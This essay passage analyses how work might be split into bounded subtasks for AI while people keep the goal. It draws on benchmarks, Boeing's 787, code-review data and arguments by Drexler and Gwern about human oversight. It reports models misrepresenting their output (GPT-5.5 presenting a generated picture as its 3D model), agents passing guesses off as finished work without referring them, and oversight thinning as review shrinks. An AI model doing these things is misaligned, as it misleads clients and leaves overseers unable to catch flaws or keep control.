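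The share of work that AI systems complete on the benchmark also depends on whether it is measured in projects or dollars. At launch, the leading system completed 2.5% of the projects but would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 they cost, or 1.2%. Another system, Grok 4, completed 2.1% of the projects and would have earned 0.6% of the money.

The Center for AI Safety reports that AI was no less successful on longer projects. It failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes. Even the best model had only about 38 successes, so this pattern could easily change. But it suggests that someone dividing work for AI shouldn't assume smaller pieces are always easier.

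### Why the exclusions don't give a share

Mazeika and colleagues also excluded categories of freelance work that inherently require teamwork or contact with the client, and categories made up mostly of open-ended roles. This left 43 of Upwork's 64 categories (their appendix gives 45). These exclusions look like a way to measure separability, and would suggest that about two-thirds of freelance work is separable.

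The calculation fails because the researchers excluded other categories for unrelated reasons. They dropped content writing because AI could already do much of it, most legal work because it contains personal information, and desktop software because evaluators couldn't view it in a web browser. Counting categories also gives a small trade the same weight as a large one. The categories are too broad to sort cleanly. "Language Tutoring & Interpretation" appears in the final set, although the researchers give tutoring as an example of work that needs contact with a client.

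The projects that remained may also look easier to specify in advance than they were. Mazeika and colleagues got each brief from the freelancer who had already finished the work, and went back for clarifications and missing material when needed, so a brief can include decisions that nobody could have written down at the start. For example, one brief asks for three bathroom designs and six furniture layouts for an apartment, with the toilet in a set position. The client might have settled on such details only after seeing some sketches.

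The total amount of freelance work doesn't set an upper or lower limit on how much work is separable. Companies keep some separable work in-house because it is secret or finding an outsider is a nuisance, and they also hire freelancers for long, open-ended roles that resemble ordinary jobs. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of online freelancing in Kenya, argues that modular, discrete tasks are easier to automate fully, while tasks interwoven with other activities are better suited to AI assistance. This is a reasonable expectation, and the freelance market would be a good place to test it, but it isn't a measurement of how much work is separable.

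Clients are also combining tasks in new ways, and AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours, according to OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), research with Upwork. Both companies profit from such projects, so independent data would be useful. If clients who used to buy a logo and a website separately now buy them together, the number of separate pieces falls even though the work is the same.

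### When is a result really accepted?

A task is separable only if the client can accept the result and move on, and that depends on how closely someone checks it. For the apartment project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of the bathroom. The Center for AI Safety found that GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator, and that the 3D model it was supposed to show was badly shaped and had no surface textures. A client who checked only the picture might have approved the work, then had to reopen it when a builder asked for measurements.

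Automatic checking made this worse. The Center had adjusted an AI judge to match human decisions on earlier models, but the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's results, while people accepted 6.25%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help someone choose between them, but not decide whether a particular piece of work was finished.

When the benchmark launched, human evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to compare an AI result with the freelancer's. Real clients have no finished version to compare it with, so they would probably need longer or miss more flaws. They would also have to check whether the result fits the rest of their work, which the benchmark doesn't test. For example, a logo as good as the freelancer's could still clash with packaging the client has already ordered.

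### Why no range is justified

These figures can't be combined into an estimate of how much work can be separated. The exposure scores cover whole occupations but ignore links between tasks. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use tasks that somebody had already separated, and neither records how much work was left out. Multiplying exposure scores by benchmark results would mix different kinds of work and different definitions of success. In the newsletter example, the separable share could be anywhere from 0% to 80% for the same number of AI-capable tasks, so even a rough range for the whole economy would be a guess.

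A company could estimate how much of its work can be separated by picking 400 random moments from a month's working hours and recording what piece of work someone was doing at each. For each piece, someone who knows the job would write a brief, and a competent outsider would do the work from it. The company would then record whether it accepted the result and whether anything else had to change over the next three months. Longer tasks are more likely to be sampled, so the result would be a share of hours, not of tasks. Using human outsiders would prevent the limits of current AI systems from affecting the result.

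With 400 pieces, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. If each piece took two hours to do and half an hour to brief, the study would need about 1,000 hours, or roughly half a year of one person's time, before any checking. It would also miss work that nobody thinks of as a piece, such as noticing a problem in somebody else's area, as Baldwin's mould-maker did, so the measured share would be too high. A second study a year later might produce a different result just because the company had rearranged its work.

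### What it would cost to make more work separable

Even a perfect survey of jobs would describe only how people arrange them now, and they could be arranged differently. The newsletter editor, for example, could decide in advance that every issue has eight stories of 300 words, each with one photograph and a 20-word caption. Captions, summaries and layout would then depend on the finished stories but wouldn't affect which stories were chosen. Only the headlines would still have to stay with the editor, and the separable share would rise from 40% to 70%.

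Doing this would take her time and make some stories worse. Suppose she needs 60 hours to work out the format and write it down. Handing out three more tasks then frees 12 hours a week, but she spends two hours on each task writing the brief and checking the result, so she saves six hours a week. She recovers the 60 hours after ten weeks, or never if she changes the format every two months. This calculation also leaves out the loss of quality when a story that deserves 900 words gets 300.

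The editor might still choose the format because she can later replace the layout or the captions without touching the rest, which is the option value Baldwin and Clark described. She can't judge whether the exchange is worthwhile from the number of separable tasks alone.

There is little evidence about how much effort it takes to separate work in real companies. The Remote Labor Index gives a hint. It began with work that people had already bought and sold as separate projects, but Mazeika and colleagues still needed several rounds of review to make the projects self-contained. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, filtering for completeness, reproducibility and professional quality reduced the initial 550 projects to 240. Some of the effort was specific to building a benchmark, such as replacing company names and converting files. But work that has never left a department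 would also lack the brief that these projects started with.

As with the annual conference, rules are easier to justify when the work repeats. A payroll department does the same job every month, so it could probably separate more of its work with modest effort. A team handling a flood or a product recall would find its rules out of date within hours.

AI could raise or lower the share of work that can be separated. Briefs would be easier to write if summaries took less work to produce and records were better. But Barres and colleagues point out that when AI speeds up tasks, people may have to adjust to one another's work more often and conditions may change faster. If the newsletter's stories changed every hour instead of every week, a page layout the editor could once have sent out on Thursday would be out of date before it came back.

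## What people must still do if they keep only the goal

Separating work takes somebody's time, and so does putting the results back together. If AI systems do only bounded subtasks, that time has to come from the people who hold the top-level goal. Suppose a town council wants fewer people to be hurt on its roads and gives AI systems all the separable work. The council still has five jobs to do:

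1. Choosing the boundaries. It could divide the work by street, or by drivers, cyclists and pedestrians.
2. Writing the interfaces. Whoever designs the crossings and whoever times the traffic lights must assume the same walking speed.
3. Judging whether the pieces fit. A good crossing on one street may send drivers past a school on the next.
4. Redrawing the division when it fails. If every change to one street moves traffic to another, dividing by street was a mistake.
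5. Revising the goal as results come in. Injuries might fall because people have stopped cycling, and the council would have to decide whether it wanted that.

### Which jobs can the council give away?

One test is whether the council could still notice and reject a result that meets every brief but defeats the purpose. The council can mostly delegate writing interfaces under this test, since none of its members needs to choose a file format. But some interfaces contain decisions about the goal. For example, whoever picks the walking speed used to time a pedestrian crossing decides which older people can cross safely. Crossing a ten-metre road takes about eight seconds at 1.2 metres per second, but 12.5 seconds at 0.8 metres per second.

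An AI system can test whether the new lights work with the new crossings, but people who know what the town wanted must judge whether the result achieves it.

An AI system can also propose boundaries, and new ones if the first set fails. But Conway argued that every division rules out some designs, so if the council sees only one proposal, the system has in effect chosen for it. The council would have a real choice if it saw two or three different divisions, with an explanation of what each makes difficult.

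Revising the goal is the only job the council can't delegate. If it delegated the other four, it would still formally control the goal, but it would learn about the missing cyclists only if a system happened to report them. To control the goal in practice, people need to know enough about the work to ask questions that nobody has raised.

### Why engine makers know more than they make

Companies that buy parts from specialists have the same problem. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, studied how aircraft engine control systems developed. They concluded that firms whose products combine several technologies need more knowledge than their own manufacturing requires. They attributed this to technologies improving at different rates, which leaves some parts behind others, and to parts depending on one another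 in ways nobody predicted.

A new sensor might measure temperature a hundred times a second when the control computer it is connected to can use only ten readings a second, though both suppliers have met their briefs. Someone who understands both sensors and computers then has to decide which part should change, even if their company makes neither.

Brusoni and Prencipe (2001) argue that making a product modular does not automatically coordinate its makers. In their account, companies they call "systems integrators" have to manage the people and activities involved, and need abilities in more fields than they work in themselves. Design rules let suppliers consult one another less often, but somebody still has to notice when the rules no longer suit the product.

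An engine maker has unusually strong reasons to keep this extra knowledge, because a mismatch can kill people. A firm that assembles office chairs could probably manage with less.

### Boeing's 787

Boeing outsourced much more of the work on its 787 Dreamliner. According to the journalist James Surowiecki, quoted in Assembly Magazine, Boeing had about fifty partners design and engineer entire sections as well as manufacture them, and built less than 40% of the aircraft itself. Boeing apparently aimed to turn its factory near Seattle into a plant that bolted together modules from elsewhere, according to a description quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review. Some of the suppliers' pieces didn't fit together.

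By February 2011, the 787 was billions of dollars over budget and about three years late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing*. Some Wall Street analysts estimated the added costs at $12 billion to $18 billion, on top of the $5 billion Boeing had planned to invest, according to a press report from the same month, reposted on Daily Kos. In that report, Boeing executive Jim Albaugh said the company had spent far more on the recovery than it would have spent keeping the key technologies closer to home.

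Boeing kept the goal and the final assembly but lost sight of much of the work in between. Scott Carson, who ran its commercial aircraft business, told Design News that Boeing could have helped its suppliers understand the challenges if it had had adequate insight into their factories. IRE's *Boeing 787's problems blamed on outsourcing, lack of oversight* quotes a Seattle Times story in which Boeing engineers blamed poor components on subcontractors working largely out of the company's view. A later study by Michael Pecht's team, summarised in CALCE's *Lessons from Boeing's 787 Dreamliner and 737 MAX*, found that outsourcing on this scale made coordination more complex and left room for opportunistic behaviour.

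Outsourcing doesn't explain the whole delay. The Los Angeles Times column also mentions new materials and a two-month strike in 2008. The wing joints didn't perform as computer models had predicted, which could have happened without outsourcing. But Boeing relied on those models to do different engineering work at the same time, and a mistake in a shared assumption affects everyone who depends on it.

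Some people at Boeing had seen the danger, including L. J. Hart-Smith, a senior engineer whose 2001 paper the Columbia Journalism Review calls prescient. An organisation can know more than it needs for the parts it makes itself and still fail if the people who divide the work don't use that knowledge.

### A thousand subtasks a day

Even a person who knows the work well can run out of time. Suppose AI systems complete 1,000 subtasks a day and refer 5% of them to the person in charge because the brief left something unsettled. At ten minutes each, the 50 referrals take 8 hours and 20 minutes. That is more than an eight-hour day, before the person has chosen any boundaries between subtasks or looked at any completed work.

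The referral rate depends on interdependence. If a subtask has links to *d* others, and each link has an independent chance *q* of raising a question that the brief doesn't answer, the share of subtasks referred is

$$1-(1-q)^d$$

When *q* is 1%, the referral rate is 1% for subtasks with one link, 4.9% with five, 9.6% with ten and 18% with twenty.

Once the work needs several people, they have to divide it, and the division can add to the load. A question about two subtasks in different people's areas takes ten minutes of each person's time. The table assumes each person has six hours a day for referrals. The last column assumes the areas are equal in size and drawn at random, so most questions involve two people.

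| Subtasks referred | Hours of answers a day | People needed if every question stays in one area | People needed if areas are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 8.3 | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 16.7 | 3 | 5 |
| 20% | 33.3 | 6 | 11 |
| 50% | 83.3 | 14 | 28 |

Badly drawn areas can therefore nearly double the number of people needed. With 11 people, it becomes less clear who holds the goal, because each answers questions about a small part of the work.

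Management researchers call the number of workers one manager can handle the *span of control*. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply the idea to AI, asking how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. Research on human managers suggests that the answer depends on the goal and the field, so one number is unlikely to fit all work.

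These sums also assume that the agents refer the right cases, but some of the models Mohammadi and colleagues tested never did. If 50 subtasks a day need a decision and the agents refer only 40, ten guesses a day pass as finished work, or about 2,500 in a working year. Checking every unreferred result for two minutes would catch some of these guesses but take 32 hours of work a day.

### Reviewing code that AI writes

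Something like this has already happened at one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, total pull requests had risen to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of human reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by adding automated review.

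| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares and the growth in volume have the same starting point, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The extra review was also thin, because the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment.

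He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company merged about the same share of pull requests as before and didn't reverse a larger share of them. Much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary, or the harm may take longer to appear, because these measures miss undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to change. The study covers one company that didn't limit its spending on AI tools, and developers chose when to start using them, so other companies may see smaller gains in output.

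People also learn what is in the program by reviewing it. As they read less of it, they lose the kind of knowledge that engine makers take care to keep, and the number of merged pull requests does not measure this loss.

Developers disagree about whether people should keep reviewing code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes two sides. One sees human review as the bottleneck that stops software teams from gaining what AI promises, while the other wants people to stay accountable and involved at every step. The company StrongDM has taken the first position to its limit by instructing its agents that people must not review code.

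### Are bounded services enough?

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that people can keep control of fast-moving work without taking part in most of it. Drexler separates three roles. *Participation* means acting inside a process, which can slow it down. *Guidance* means setting objectives and assessing results, and *monitoring* means watching for danger so that people can step in. He argues that guidance and monitoring can run alongside basic AI research without delaying it.

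He doesn't extend this argument to applications that affect the world directly. He expects many of those to need extensive human involvement, and he thinks oversight adds value there because designing something for people includes finding out what they want. Competition may push people to let AI systems control missile defences or rapid trading, where speed matters most. It gives them much less reason to hand over strategy, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and people usually have time to choose.

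Drexler answers the problem of integration by treating coordination as another service. In his example of medical research, different AI systems would run experiments, model biology, compare proposals and manage projects, while people oversaw investment and clinical trials. But the coordinating service's task, like that of Ju's orchestrator, would not be small. Drexler himself says there is no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents.

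In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern expects people to lose even the role of choosing among options. The essay mainly answers Holden Karnofsky's proposal for "tool AI", which would work out and display possible actions but leave people to carry them out. Much of the argument also applies to bounded services.

By Amdahl's law, if people account for a fraction *h* of the time a job takes, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading system, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed. A competitor that removes the overseer avoids this limit.

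Gwern also argues that an agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can always choose not to act. When acting helps, such as in deciding which data to collect next, the agent should do better if it has had enough experience to learn when to act.

The essay's history of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help, shows how a human role can shrink. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, people picked from moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings.

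Chess suits this argument unusually well because everybody agrees on what counts as winning. The council has no such agreed definition of success, and a faster system can't settle how it should weigh injuries against a loss of cycling. Gwern's argument is more persuasive for work whose goal can be fully written down in advance, and Drexler's for work in which people discover what they want along the way.

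Amdahl's law is also a weaker objection to Drexler than it first appears. If people spend one hour choosing a strategy for a job that takes 100 hours, AI could make the job up to 100 times as fast. If they have to spend 25 of the 100 hours answering questions and checking pieces, the limit is four times. How much speed people give up by staying in control therefore depends on how often the work needs them, which depends on how well it divides into subtasks.

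The experiments with agent teams don't settle whether wider scope wins, because dividing the work hurt in programming but helped in everyday tasks.

### Dividing until somebody can check

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose *contract-first decomposition*, a rule for choosing how to divide a task. The delegator, which may be a person or an AI system, hands over a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps dividing the task until each piece suits an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated test.

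The rule would prevent some of the problems with unclear briefs and unnoticed failures, but it relies on smaller pieces being easier to verify. A designer can check a logo's colours, size and legibility separately, and the logo can pass all three checks and still not be good. Tomašev and colleagues accept that highly subjective tasks like this usually need a person to supply the values and give repeated feedback. Someone must also check the finished whole, which the rule doesn't cover, because pieces that each pass can still make a poor whole, as Golatkar and colleagues showed.

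Tomašev and colleagues also describe a *complexity floor*. Delegation takes time for negotiating, writing the contract and verifying the result, so doing a short, routine task directly can be quicker. This can conflict with the first rule. Suppose a job takes ten hours and each delegated piece adds six minutes of overhead. Ten pieces add an hour, but 100 add ten hours, as much as the job itself. If the job must be split into 100 pieces before anyone can verify them, no division is both verifiable and worth the effort.

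Their delegators also have to redraw the division during the work, for example when someone changes the objective, a resource becomes too expensive, or a piece fails its check. These events are fairly easy to detect, but a mistake in the division itself may not be. The council might not learn that dividing by street was wrong until traffic rose outside the school, after every piece had passed its check.

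### Three ways to reduce the load

People could hand out larger subtasks. Suppose the 1,000 daily subtasks become 100 groups of ten, and 40 of the 50 daily questions concern links inside a group, so the agent doing that group can settle them itself. Even at 20 minutes each, the remaining ten questions would take 3.3 hours instead of 8.3. But people would no longer see the other 40 decisions each day. Some would be technical details, but others, like the walking speed at a crossing, would affect what the goal means in practice. A wider task also gives each agent more use for extra resources.

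Alternatively, people could let an AI system do the integration. It could compare the pieces, find conflicts and redraw boundaries faster than any person. But this gives up the central idea of the original proposal, that no AI system works on the whole job. People could allow the integrator to propose changes and report conflicts but not to start work. They could also have other AI systems criticise its proposals, as Drexler suggests, which helps if the critics don't make the same mistakes.

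That arrangement still depends on how carefully people consider the proposals. If they approve most of them without comment, as the busy reviewers did, the integrator effectively makes the decisions. Tomašev and colleagues warn that when each agent in a long chain of delegation carries out any instruction that doesn't break a firm rule, a small misunderstanding at the top can pass all the way down. If each hand-over preserves the original intention 95% of the time, five in a row preserve it only 77% of the time. The researchers want agents to challenge an ambiguous request or ask a person, which would make the work safer but bring back some of the referrals.

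The third way is to redesign the work so it divides more easily. This keeps most of the original proposal, because the subtasks stay small and people set the boundaries. The council could adopt one standard crossing for every street, with fixed dimensions and signal times. AI systems could then prepare each site separately, and an inspector could check each one against the standard.

The council gives up some quality, as the newsletter editor does with her fixed format. It also needs people who notice when the standard is out of date, perhaps because electric scooters now move faster than it allows for. And a standard that is easy to check can gradually replace the goal without anyone deciding that it should. The council can count new crossings every month, while injuries on a single street are so rare that it may take years to see a change, so the council may start to judge its progress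 by the number of crossings.
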